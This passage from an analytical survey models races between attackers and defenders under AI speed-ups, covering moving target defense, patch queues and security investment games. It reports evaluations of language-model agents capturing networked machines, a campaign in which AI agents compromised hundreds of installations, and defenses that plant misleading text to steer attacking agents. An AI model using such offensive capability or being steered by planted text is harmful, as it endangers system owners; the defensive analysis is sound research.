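PLADD does not model which configuration a defender switches to when it morphs. In practice, a defender has a limited set of configurations. Some are easier to attack than others, and some pairs are expensive to switch between. *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (Li and Zheng, 2019) combines the choice of configuration with the choice of when to switch. Li and Zheng describe it as the first paper to do so.

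For each configuration, the defender announces the probabilities with which it will choose the next one and how long it will stay there. The attacker knows this strategy and which configuration the defender has just left. It guesses where the defender has gone, and its attack can succeed only if the guess is right. The defender chooses its strategy to minimize the sum of its losses to attacks and its switching costs over the long run. Leader-and-follower models of this kind are still common. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) attributes this to defenders committing to a strategy and rarely updating it after deployment.

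In Li and Zheng's simulations, with 5 to 30 configurations, the defender's costs fell as the number of configurations rose and as attacks took longer. A simplified calculation, which is not Li and Zheng's but keeps their rule of one guess per period, shows how more configurations can offset faster attacks. Suppose there are n equally good configurations, each switch costs k_D, and the defender chooses the next configuration at random. The attacker guesses right once in n times, so the defender's smallest loss is about √(2k_D × μ/n). With the earlier values and four configurations, the defender switches every 4.9 days and loses 4% instead of 8%. If the attacker becomes 25 times as fast, the defender can offset this with 25 times as many configurations. More configurations don't help against an attacker who can test them all at once.

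Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, added several types of attacker and used data on real vulnerabilities from 2013 to 2016. Their defender runs a web application in PHP or Python with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database, giving four configurations. Renewing a configuration in place costs 2, and switching to another costs between 4 and 12. A multiplier sets the weight of these costs relative to losses from attacks.

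When the multiplier was small, the defender changed often. From 0.3 upwards it always waited for the longest period the model allowed. Between 0.2 and 0.9 it alternated between the two PostgreSQL configurations, and from 0.9 upwards it stayed in one of them and only renewed it on schedule. If AI halved switching costs for a defender with a multiplier of 1, the defender would start alternating between the two configurations again.

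The threshold values mean little outside the example because Li and colleagues took attack speeds from a standard 0-to-10 score for how easy a vulnerability is to exploit. A flaw with a score of 8 is easier to exploit than one with a score of 4, but the attack doesn't necessarily take half as long.

All these attackers have a speed that the defender cannot affect. In Tulane University's browser game *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time*, the attacker chooses a search rate in each round, at a cost proportional to that rate. Its best choice is not to search at all if the defender always moves within √(2c) days, where c is the cost, in days of control, of a rate of one success per day. If c is 2, moving every 2 days deters the attacker. If AI cuts c by a factor of 25, the defender must move every 0.4 days, which is five times as often. In FlipIt, the same cut in the attacker's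 move cost would require the defender to move 25 times as often. The √(2c) threshold is a calculation from the game's rules.

### Experiments with learning attackers

A defender's changes have to follow some routine, and an attacker may learn it. Researchers at Sandia and Purdue University tested this on MIL-STD-1553, a standard for the onboard networks of many military aircraft and spacecraft. These networks have only 31 addresses, and some people doubted that shuffling so few could hide anything. Two devices on a test network changed their addresses whenever one sent the other a coded message. The Purdue team trained a long short-term memory network, a neural network that learns sequences, to predict the next addresses from traffic logs.

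Sandia National Laboratories' *Hackers could try to take over a military aircraft* reports the results on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. The network scored 0.9 against a simple routine and could predict the next three addresses. It scored 0.2 against a more dynamic routine, which the team considered close to random. The difference came from the quality of the routine, since the logs, the network and the number of addresses were comparable. The score of 0.2 applies to one learning method and a limited set of logs, and a stronger learner might find a pattern that this one missed. Indu Manickam of Sandia noted that software only produces numbers that look random, so a programmed routine always contains some pattern.

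Repetition can make a defender predictable even when its random number generator is sound. Some power grid operators could adjust the electrical properties of their lines so that forged sensor readings no longer match the grid. A program that always picks the best adjustment will pick the same one whenever conditions are similar, and an adaptive attacker can exploit that. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) describes a generative model trained on many adjustments that are nearly as good, so that operators can vary their choice.

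Defenders can use prediction too. In *LLM* (short for "LSTM Look-Ahead Moving Target Defense", not "large language model"), Li (2026) trained the same type of network as the Purdue team to predict which addresses an attacker will scan next. The defender can then focus its changes on those addresses, whereas ordinary shuffling adds overhead even when nobody is attacking. Li reports better security and lower overhead than a baseline shuffling strategy.

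*MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) measured timing directly in a small simulated company network whose traffic paths changed every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Attackers followed one of three multi-stage plans to steal data from a database. When the paths changed every 10 seconds, 4% to 20% of attacks succeeded, and attacks took 160 to 311 seconds to complete. The changes did not interrupt service. The attackers knew that the network had a dynamic defense but not its schedule, so the experiment does not show how well the defense would withstand an attacker who studied it.

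Most tests of language models as attackers have the opposite gap. Zheng and Zhu write in *ZERO-APT* (2026) that researchers typically evaluate these agents against static targets that neither detect attacks nor respond to them. Their own system adds a second language model that watches the machine's activity logs and detects attacks in real time. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded, captured all six targets in an undefended network of 6 machines and 20 of 30 in one of 30 machines. The second half of that study tested active defenses, including one AI defender per machine, but not moving target defenses. A direct test would set a capable language model against a network that changes on a schedule, and let the model keep notes from one change to the next.

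Language models may also be easier to mislead than other attackers. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes defenses that plant misleading text where an attacking agent will read it, which works because such agents depend heavily on the text they observe. The planted text is a form of chaff, and in PLADD's terms it would lower the attacker's success rate after every change.

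### When faster learning defeats the defense

An attacker can learn where things are now, such as a server's current address. That knowledge becomes useless when the defender changes them, so learning it faster only forces the defender to switch more often. Because each switch has a cost, the square-root formulas call for switching five times as often against an attacker 25 times as fast, and the loss still rises about fivefold. To keep the loss unchanged, the cost per switch would also have to fall by a factor of 25. Once that cost, measured in time, exceeds the average length of an attack, switching is not worthwhile at any rate.

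An attacker can also get better at breaking into unfamiliar systems, which can defeat moving target defense entirely. In the loss formula, the loss with plain resets depends on the cost of a reset multiplied by the rate of repeat attacks, while the loss with reconfiguration depends on its higher cost multiplied by the slower rate of first attacks. As a rule of thumb, reconfiguring is therefore worthwhile only if it slows the next attack by a larger factor than it raises the cost. If reconfiguring costs three times as much as a reset, it has to make the next attack take more than three times as long.

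In the first PLADD example, a first attack takes ten times as long as a repeat attack. If AI makes both five times as fast, the ratio is still ten. The defender should keep reconfiguring, but every 11 days instead of every 43, and its payoff falls from 0.93 to 0.74. Retaking control without reconfiguring would give it only 0.57. If AI makes only the first attack five times as fast, the ratio falls to two and reconfiguring is no longer worthwhile.

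This second case seems more likely. A repeat attack often means rerunning a saved script, which leaves AI little to shorten, while exploring an unfamiliar network takes a lot of reading and trial and error. Defenders can respond by lowering the cost of their changes, since only the ratio of the two costs matters.

An attacker could also learn the routine behind the changes, and switching faster makes this worse because each change gives the attacker another example, as each move did for QFlip. If an attacker needs 100 changes to find the pattern, a defender who switches every 2.4 days has about eight months, and one who switches every 0.24 days has 24 days. A defender who speeds up should therefore replace the routine after a set number of changes rather than on a set date.

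Even a perfectly random routine gives limited protection when it has few possibilities to choose from. To try all 31 addresses within ten seconds, an attacker needs about three attempts a second. With a million addresses, the attacker would need 100,000 a second, which is much harder to do and easier to notice.

Finally, some of an attacker's knowledge survives every change. If PHP and Python versions of an application share the same flawed database, switching between them doesn't hinder an attacker who exploits that flaw. In PLADD's terms, the first attack after a change is then as fast as a repeat attack, so the defender spends the effort of a change but gains only a reset. Only a patch removes the attacker's advantage, and its benefit lasts until someone finds the next flaw.

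## Races and backlogs when vulnerabilities keep arriving

Each new flaw starts another race between someone building an exploit and someone installing a fix.

### The race for one flaw

Suppose the attacker finishes exploits at a rate of λ_A per day and the defender installs patches at a rate of λ_D per day. Suppose also that both processes are memoryless, meaning that these rates stay constant however long the work has taken. Each side's chance of finishing next is then proportional to its rate, so

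Chance that the attacker finishes first = λ_A/(λ_A + λ_D)

If an exploit takes 30 days on average and a patch takes 10, the attacker wins 25% of races. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, the attacker still wins 25%. If the attacker becomes ten times as fast and the defender only twice as fast, the attacker wins about 63%.

As in FlipIt, equal speed-ups stay neutral even when the work isn't memoryless, provided that every duration shrinks.

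The same odds can still mean more damage when new flaws arrive more often. If attackers win 25% of races, a company with 4 new flaws a month loses one race a month on average, and a company with 40 loses ten. The formula also treats both speeds as fixed, although in practice each side chooses how much to spend on speed.

### Waits and head starts

Many defenders cannot start at once. They may have to test an update, get approval or wait for a maintenance window. If the defender has to wait w days before starting, it wins only if the attacker fails to finish during the wait and then loses the race that follows:

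Chance that the attacker finishes first = 1 − e^(−λ_A × w) × λ_D/(λ_A + λ_D)

A defender can also have a fixed head start of h days when the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor confidentially, so that work on the fix begins before attackers know about the flaw. The attacker then wins with probability e^(−λ_D × h) × λ_A/(λ_A + λ_D).

The table gives calculations from these two formulas, not published results. Both sides start with an average of 30 days, so without a wait or head start the attacker would win half the races in every row.

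| Speed-up of both sides | Attacker wins if the defender waits 7 days | Attacker wins if the defender has a 7-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% |

A seven-day wait before patching matters little when an exploit takes a month, but a lot when it takes three days. Once the attacker is ten times as fast, even a defender who patched instantly after the wait would lose 90% of races. To keep the original 60% win rate, the defender would have to cut the wait to about 17 hours, the same tenfold reduction as in all the other times in the race.

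Waiting to install a new release can protect the defender. Attackers sometimes publish a poisoned version of a popular software package, and tools that immediately install every new release spread it. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a case in which the poisoned versions were available for about two hours, so a short delay would have avoided them. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's announcement that Dependabot, its tool for updating the outside code a program relies on, now waits by default until a release is at least three days old. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* gives settings for a seven-day wait in several similar tools.

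A three-day wait would, by the formula, raise the attacker's chance from 50% to 55% at the original speeds and to 82% if both sides were ten times as fast. The tools limit this risk by exempting security updates, according to *patch fast let it bake*. But the exemption depends on someone labelling the update as a security fix. If a developer fixes a flaw in a routine release without saying so, the wait applies, and an attacker who compares the old and new code may work out what changed.

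A head start helps the vendor that writes the fix, but the owners of affected machines usually learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers. The head start also disappears if an attacker has already found the same flaw, and AI search could make this more common.

### When fixes queue up

A patch also waits when the staff are still busy with earlier ones. Suppose a team can fix R flaws a month and γ new ones arrive. In the simplest queue, with memoryless arrivals and fixes, the time from a flaw's arrival to its fix is also memoryless, with a rate of R − γ. The race formula therefore still works if R − γ, the effective patching rate, replaces λ_D.

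If a team can fix 10 flaws a month and receives 8, each flaw takes half a month on average, including time in the queue. An attacker who needs a month on average wins a third of the races. If arrivals rise to 9.5 a month, the team's average time becomes two months and the attacker wins two thirds, although neither side has slowed down. At 10 or more arrivals a month, the backlog grows without limit.

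Defenders' own AI searches are one source of newly arriving vulnerabilities. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had identified 271 bugs for the Firefox 150 release alone. They argue that finding candidate flaws now takes little effort and that the shortage is of people to check, review and release fixes. False reports take up these people's time too. If checking a report takes two hours and one report in ten is genuine, they spend 20 hours checking for each genuine flaw before anyone starts to fix it.

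How long a surge in discoveries lasts depends on the supply of undiscovered flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this supply as a pool that new code refills and searching drains. Faster searching raises discoveries at first, but it also shrinks the pool. If programmers keep introducing flaws at the same rate, discoveries eventually fall back to that rate.

In an example with invented numbers, programmers add 10 flaws a month and searchers find 2% of the hidden flaws each month, so the hidden pool settles at 500 and searchers find 10 a month. AI then makes searching five times as effective. Discoveries jump to 50 a month, then decline towards 10 as the pool shrinks towards 100. If a team can fix 15 flaws a month, its backlog peaks at about 246 after 21 months and takes almost seven years to clear. If it can fix 30 a month, the backlog peaks at about 61 and clears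 in 16 months. Doubling the team's capacity clears the backlog five times as fast because only the capacity left over after fixing new arrivals reduces the backlog. If AI also leads programmers to write more flawed code, part of the increase in discoveries is permanent.

Without using real data, Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems in which an intruder can spread from one to another. When a few hubs dominated the network and discovery was eight times as fast, the risk score was lower after doubling repair capacity (0.66) than after dividing the network into segments (0.83). It was 0.62 with both. The paper nevertheless says that segmentation can do more than faster repair in such networks.

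There is some evidence that real queues are already overloaded. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) examined 2,000 issues each from the Apache projects and Mozilla. About 94% of the Apache issues and nearly all of the Mozilla ones joined queues where work was arriving at least as fast as people completed it. These trackers contain ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, so the figures don't show that security fixes are falling behind.

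An overloaded team can still fix the most serious flaws promptly if it takes them first. At Apache, an issue's priority label had almost no relation to how fast people fixed it. When Stucke replayed the records with the same capacity but put the most severe issues first, the wait for critical issues fell by 227 days for Apache and 59 days for Mozilla. Nobody has tried this reordering in practice, and it makes less severe issues wait longer. It also relies on knowing which flaws attackers will use.

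### Adding attackers to the queue

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (April 2026) models the race and the queue together. A flaw joins the queue when it appears and leaves when the defender patches it or an attacker first exploits it. The defender has a limited staff and a limited total patching rate, and gives every flaw the same priority.

In the paper's AI example, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time, the defender can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit more flaws when more are open. AI then multiplies the rates by four. The "exposed surface" is the average number of open flaws as a percentage of a reference level, so it is useful only for comparing runs.

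| | Flaws arriving | Patching capacity | Exposed surface | Exploits per unit of time | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 42% | 2.06 | 41% |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 42% | 8.24 | 41% |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 81% | 13.23 | 66% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. As in the simple race, AI on both sides leaves each flaw's chance of being exploited unchanged. Exploits become four times as frequent only because four times as many flaws arrive. The paper's introduction calls this increase faster than proportional, but in its figures the increase is proportional.

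The table's exact figures need caution. Every flaw leaves the queue through a patch or an exploit, so if 5 arrive and the defender can patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5 in the long run, more than the 2.06 in the table. The same reasoning gives minimums of 10 and 17.5 for the other two runs. The pattern stays the same, but the damage from one-sided AI is somewhat worse than the table shows.

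In an overloaded queue, the number of exploited flaws depends on arrivals and patching capacity and hardly at all on the attackers' speed. Suppose AI makes attackers four times as fast at exploiting each open flaw, but 5 new flaws still arrive per unit of time. The defender is still patching at full capacity, so attackers still exploit about 2.5 flaws per unit of time. The average number of open flaws falls from about 100 to about 25 because attackers remove flaws from the queue sooner, so a shrinking backlog might be a bad sign. These results depend on the model's rule that a flaw disappears once someone exploits it, whereas a real one stays open to other attackers until the owner patches it.

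The paper tests the model on ARVO, which covers more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects from December 2016 to May 2024. ARVO records when people reported and fixed each flaw but contains no exploits, so the test covers only the patching half of the model. When the researchers split the period into segments and fitted each one separately, the model closely reproduced the distribution of backlog sizes. The estimated number of people fixing flaws stayed between 220 and 250, while their total output varied between 30 and 270.

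Fixing times in ARVO were heavy-tailed, with very long delays much more common than a memoryless process would produce, so the average is a poor guide to who wins the race. Suppose 90% of patches take 2 days and 10% take 282 days, for an average of 30. An attacker who also averages 30 days wins about 16% of the races, not 50%, and nearly two thirds of those wins come from the slowest tenth of patches. Speeding up the typical patch would therefore help less than speeding up the slowest ones.

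The patching capacity in these models can at least be measured. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, inferred the number of staff and their output from the dates when flaws or tickets were opened and closed. They report 91% to 96% accuracy on ARVO, a public dataset of open-source vulnerabilities, and on records from one logistics company. Because ARVO is public, an outsider could presumably make the same estimate and see when a project is overloaded.

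### Attackers who attract more attackers

In the queueing model, a flaw is removed after one exploit. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, from October 2026, instead counts every exploit of a flaw until the defender patches it. The defender has to discover the flaw and then patch it, and patching may involve a queue. Attackers arrive independently at a steady rate, and each active attacker also attracts others, as happens when a working exploit circulates. Each attacker exploits the flaw once and leaves.

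The growth rate of attacker activity is the rate at which each attacker attracts others minus the rate at which each one leaves. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if this growth rate is below both the defender's discovery rate and its effective patching rate, which is patching capacity minus the arrival rate of flaws.

The chance that a flaw is still open after t days shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the defender's slower step, while the expected number of attackers grows exponentially. If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance shrinks, the rare flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many exploits that the average number per flaw is infinite, even though most flaws are exploited only a few times. The number of machines is finite, so in practice an "infinite" average means that a handful of neglected flaws account for most of the damage.

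The paper's example starts with attacker growth at 0.15, discovery at 0.25 and effective patching at 0.20, which gives 34 expected exploits per flaw. AI then doubles the attackers' arrival and attraction rates and the defender's discovery and patching rates. Attacker growth rises to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and effective patching to 1.20. Discovery is now slower than attacker growth, so the expected number of exploits is unbounded.

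Equal speed-ups appear to favour the attacker here because the paper holds two rates fixed: the arrival of new flaws and the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves. A calculation from the paper's formula shows that if AI doubled those rates too, the expected number of exploits would stay at exactly 34. As with the seven-day wait, the attacker's apparent advantage comes from the steps that don't speed up. If only the arrival of new flaws stayed fixed, the expected number would fall to about 7, because attackers would also leave twice as fast.

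The assumption behind that last result is doubtful, because an attacker with an automated tool can exploit the same flaw on hundreds of machines without leaving. The paper itself cites a 2026 campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print management system, and compromised at least 440 installations.

How the defender divides its effort matters more than the equal speed-up. The paper proves that the best way to split a fixed budget between discovery and patching is to make the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate (net of arrivals). The doubled defender in the example has a discovery rate of 0.50 and an effective patching rate of 1.20. Shifting capacity from patching to discovery until both rates are 0.85 would cut the expected number of exploits from unbounded to about 3.8, well below the 34 before AI. This figure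 is calculated from the paper's formula and assumes that patching effort converts freely into discovery effort.

The unbounded result also requires attackers never to lose interest. In the paper's other model, each attacker attracts fewer newcomers as time passes, so the expected number of exploits has a ceiling however slow the defender is. Exploits of the phf flaw of the 1990s followed this pattern more closely.

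### Needing every system, or any one

So far each flaw has been a separate contest, but an attacker may need several successes, or only one of many. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends FlipIt to several resources. In its AND version, the attacker controls the system only while holding every resource, while in its OR version holding any one is enough.

Coordination matters as well as speed. In the AND version, the attacker does best to take all the resources at once, and the defender does best to retake them at different times, since holding one locks the attacker out. In the OR version the advice reverses, and the defender should reset everything together. For cryptographic keys, this means staggering the updates if an attacker needs all of them and changing them simultaneously if one is enough. However, a shared schedule is wasteful when some resources cost much more to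 take or reset than others.

The table applies their formulas to five resources when both sides move completely at random. The first column is the attacker's move rate divided by the defender's for each resource.

| Attacker's relative rate | One resource | All five needed, attacker uncoordinated | All five needed, attacker coordinated | Any one enough, defender uncoordinated | Any one enough, defender coordinated |
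|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | under 0.01% | 2% | 38% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 17% | 97% | 83% |
| 10 | 91% | 62% | 67% | nearly 100% | 98% |

Speeding up both sides equally again changes nothing, but the number of resources determines how large a lead each side needs. If the attacker needs only one of five resources, a defender who moves ten times as often still loses control a third of the time. If the attacker needs all five and both sides move at the same rate, attacking them all at once raises the share of time it controls them all from 3% to 17%. AI that helped an attacker coordinate in this way could therefore matter even if it didn't make any single break-in faster.

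These figures assume fixed rates. Laszka and colleagues looked for an equilibrium by letting each side in turn choose its best reply to the other. In most cases the replies never settled, which suggests no equilibrium exists. Leslie and colleagues avoided the problem by asking how many resources a defender should set up, and how many of them an attacker should have to capture, so that attacking isn't worthwhile.

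A stream of flaws in one exposed server is an OR game, meaning the attacker needs to win only one race to break in. If 20 flaws a year affect the server and the attacker has an independent 5% chance of winning each race, the chance of at least one break-in during the year is 64%. If the attacker's chance per race doubles to 10%, the yearly chance rises to 88%.

Attacks on a modern browser or phone are closer to the AND version, since they usually need a chain of several flaws. Suppose a chain needs one flaw in each of three layers, and each layer has an open flaw the attacker can use 20% of the time. If the layers are independent, the attacker has a complete chain 0.8% of the time. If backlogs raise each layer's figure to 60%, the attacker has a complete chain about 22% of the time, so tripling the figure for each layer multiplies the overall figure by 27. Faster patching has the same effect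 in reverse. The layers may not be independent, though, if one team patches all three or a new AI model exposes flaws in all of them in the same week.

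## Games in which both sides choose how much to invest

In the races so far, each side's speed was given, but in practice people buy speed by hiring staff or paying for computation. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as an attacker in 2026, it budgeted 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt, or about $12,500, according to *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026). None of the models tested with that budget showed signs of diminishing returns. The essay concludes that defenders have to spend more on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them. Whether that follows depends on how each side reacts to the other's spending.

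### When a response offsets an advantage

Suppose that if the attacker wins a memoryless race, it gains 1 and the defender loses 1, and that each side pays in proportion to the speed it buys. The figures in the next two paragraphs are calculations, not published results.

If speed costs both sides the same, each spends 0.25 and wins half the races. AI then cuts the attacker's cost of speed to a quarter of the defender's. If the defender kept spending 0.25, the attacker would win 75% of races. But the defender now gets less for its money, so it cuts its spending to 0.16, and the attacker wins 80%.

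If the attacker instead starts with a price four times the defender's and wins 20% of races, the same cut makes the prices equal. A defender who didn't react would lose 60% of races, but the defender's best reply is to raise spending from 0.16 to 0.25, which limits the attacker to 50%. Extra speed is worth most in a close race, so a defender who was ahead responds to the cut by spending more, while one who was level or behind spends less.

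The advantage can also shift from one side to the other when both increase their investment together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that growth in investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. This could happen if each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability f, which rises with investment. The probability that the attacker finds a flaw and the defender misses it is then f × (1 − f). This rises to 25% at f = 0.5 and then falls towards zero, because a very thorough defender misses few flaws.

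### Buying discovery and repair

The standard model of security spending, which Gordon and Loeb published in 2002, has no attacker who reacts. Ebel and Mitra added one in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). In their model, the defender's best spending is generally well above the Gordon–Loeb level and can jump abruptly as the system's initial vulnerability changes.

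In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan divide the defender's spending between finding flaws and cleaning up after attacks. They have AI systems in mind, where the flaw might be a prompt that makes an assistant leak private data, but the algebra would be the same for any flaw that both sides are looking for. The game has three steps:

1. The defender buys a discovery rate m, at which it finds and fixes the flaw, and a repair rate μ, at which it ends a compromise. (In the moving target games, μ was the rate of successful attacks.)
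2. The attacker sees both rates and chooses a search effort a. This effort finds the flaw at rate r × a and costs c_A × a, paid in advance.
3. The two race to find the flaw. If the attacker wins, it gains v per day until the repair, which takes 1/μ days on average.

The attacker's payoff is therefore

(v/μ) × r × a/(r × a + m) − c_A × a

The first unit of effort is the most productive. A little effort raises the chance of winning by r/m per unit, and a win is worth v/μ, so the attacker earns v × r/(m × μ) per unit at a cost of c_A. If even that loses money, the attacker does best not to search at all. The defender therefore deters the attacker when

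m × μ ≥ v × r/c_A

This condition doesn't compare the two sides' spending, so the essay's rule is too simple for an attacker who weighs costs. The rule is more accurate for a government that values access so highly that no affordable defense reaches the threshold.

The threshold is θ = v × r/c_A. If AI makes the attacker's search ten times as productive, θ rises tenfold, and a defender who was just at the threshold can restore deterrence by making discovery and repair each about 3.2 times as fast. Making search, discovery and repair all ten times as fast would leave the defender ahead, unlike in FlipIt, because a compromise that lasts a tenth as long earns a tenth as much for the same search effort. That advantage disappears if each unit of search effort also costs a tenth as much.

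The advantage also depends on the attacker's gain growing with time. An attacker who copies a customer database in ten minutes gets the full gain before any realistic repair. If the gain is a fixed amount G, the condition becomes m ≥ G × r/c_A, and faster repair does not deter attacks. These extensions are calculated from the model and are not results in the paper.

### Why attackers may try harder first

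Below the threshold, the attacker's best reply to the defender's rates gives

Attacker's discovery rate = √(θ × m/μ) − m

Chance of compromise = 1 − √(m × μ/θ)

As the defender's discovery rate rises from a low level, the attacker searches harder, because it must be faster to win a prize that is still worth having. By the first formula, the attacker's effort peaks when m × μ reaches a quarter of θ, at which point the attacker wins half the races. Its effort then falls to zero as the defender's rate keeps rising. The chance of compromise falls throughout, so a team that improves its testing may see more probing even as it becomes safer.

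Majumdar and Chavan illustrate the model with invented numbers. The defender starts with m = μ = 1, the attacker has v = 4, r = 1 and c_A = 1, so θ = 4, and compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time. With no further investment, the attacker wins half the races. In one of their cases, each extra unit of discovery rate costs 1.5 and each extra unit of repair rate costs 2. The next table varies the cost of extra repair rate. The second row is their case, and the others are calculated from their formulas.

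| Price of repair | Discovery rate bought | Repair rate bought | Chance of compromise | Average compromise time per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 33% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 25% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When the price of repair halves from 4 to 2, compromises get shorter but no rarer. The defender buys discovery until the benefit of buying more equals its price. That benefit depends only on the product m × μ, so the product stays the same when repair gets cheaper, and the defender buys more repair and less discovery. The chance of compromise also depends only on the product, so it does not change. Once the defender has cut discovery back to its starting level, cheaper repair also makes attacks less frequent and eventually deters them.

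A security team that used AI to speed up its clean-up work could therefore be better off even if it counted as many break-ins as before.

Cheaper attacks also lead the defender to invest more in repair. With discovery at 0.6 and repair at 1.2, the defender deters the attacker as long as c_A is at least 0.6. At c_A = 0.125, it raises its repair rate to 2.40 and buys no extra discovery. Its total cost, counting spending and losses, is 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it could only buy discovery.

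Deterrence also fails gradually here. By the paper's formula, the chance of compromise rises from zero to about 2% if c_A falls 2% below 0.6. In the FlipIt game with an announced schedule, a fall of similar size took the attacker's share of control from zero to 87%. When attacking is barely profitable, a FlipIt attacker already moves often, while the attacker in this game makes very little effort.

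Defenders can also invest in measures that slow the attacker down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) lists human approval for risky actions, limits on data transfers and account lock-outs. In its model, a defender who loses relative speed can compensate by adding layers of defense in linear proportion to the loss. Attackers also often choose to take some steps slowly to avoid setting off alerts, and AI may not shorten those steps much.

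### When an AI laboratory sets both speeds

If attackers and defenders use the same AI model, its developer influences the speed of both. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, a laboratory chooses how long defenders have exclusive access to a new model while attackers keep the previous generation. The laboratory can also release the model to everyone at once or withhold it from both sides.

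The attacker and defender then race over one to three flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, and customers take another nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker has to either find the flaw and build an exploit or work backwards from the released patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and the AI model it uses determines its chance of success. For each week in which the attacker uses a working exploit, the defender loses an amount equal to the share of machines that still lack the patch.

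Landolt and colleagues had no measurements of these chances, so they asked GPT-5.1 to estimate them from benchmark results in the roles of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The next table is calculated from the average of the five experts' estimates and assumes that a side works on only one flaw.

| Model that both sides use | Average weeks to a working exploit | Average weeks to a released patch |
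|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's score barely changed, from −13.8 to −13.2. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides speed up but the defender ends up hardly better off. They call the change symmetric because both sides have the same model, but the speed-ups are unequal. The panel estimates that AI makes the attacker's work about 5.6 times as fast and the defender's about 3.4 times as fast, and that installation doesn't speed up at all. The result fits the earlier finding that equal speed-ups are neutral only when they apply to every step.

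Keeping attackers on Opus 4.6 while defenders used Mythos Preview improved the defender's score to −9.5 and cut the frequency of attacks to 0.26. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's score minus a penalty for each week of delay. In the main example, this payoff was highest with a 24-week window, which achieved most of the gain.

The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated chances at random, and some window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws for every new model. But the best length depended heavily on other modelling choices. With one flaw instead of two, the best window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks. The researchers also had no data on what delay costs a laboratory, and chose a value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum.

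Two other assumptions bias the model in opposite directions. The defender sees exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender does. The attacker cares only about damage and pays nothing to attack, so it attacks more than a real one would. The model also has only one laboratory. If a competitor released an equally capable AI model during the window, the head start would end early.

### Investment that wears down the other side

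So far, one side's spending has not made the other's equipment worse. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that attackers' AI does exactly this, for example by learning to evade a detection tool or flooding its operators with false alarms. The chance of a breach in Bono's model is

q = q₀ × h/(q₀ × h + (1 − q₀) × (1 + δ × d × s))

Here q₀ is the chance before either side invests in AI, d is the defender's investment, and s is the range of warning signals the defender can process. The attacker's investment, a, raises h, the strength of its attacks, and lowers δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defense.

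The arms-race ratio R compares the two sides at the margin. It is the increase in q from one more unit of attacker investment, divided by the decrease from one more unit of defender investment. Before anyone has invested, R = α/(δ₀ × s), where α is the initial growth rate of h and δ₀ is the initial value of δ. Afterwards it is

R = (growth rate of h) × (1 + δds)/(δs) + (rate of decline of δ) × d

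Bono calls the second term the erosion premium. It grows with d because a bigger defense gives the attacker more to undermine. As an invented example, suppose R starts at 0.5 and that, after the attacker has invested one unit, h is growing at a rate of 1/3, δ is declining at a rate of 1/2, and δs is 1. Then R = (1 + d)/3 + d/2, which is 0.33 if the defender has invested nothing (d = 0), 1 at d = 0.8 and 2 at d = 2.

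Defending still helps when R is above 1, since each unit of d lowers the chance of a breach. R measures units of deployed AI, not dollars, so a defender who pays less per unit may do well even at a high R. As in Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker may respond to a stronger defense by investing more at first and less later.

Bono also gives conditions under which the arms race has at most one equilibrium with both sides investing. The proof has a gap because it assumes the attacker anticipates how the defender will react, as in a game where the attacker commits first, whereas the paper is meant to analyse simultaneous choices. The formula for R does not depend on this proof.

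### What shared signals change

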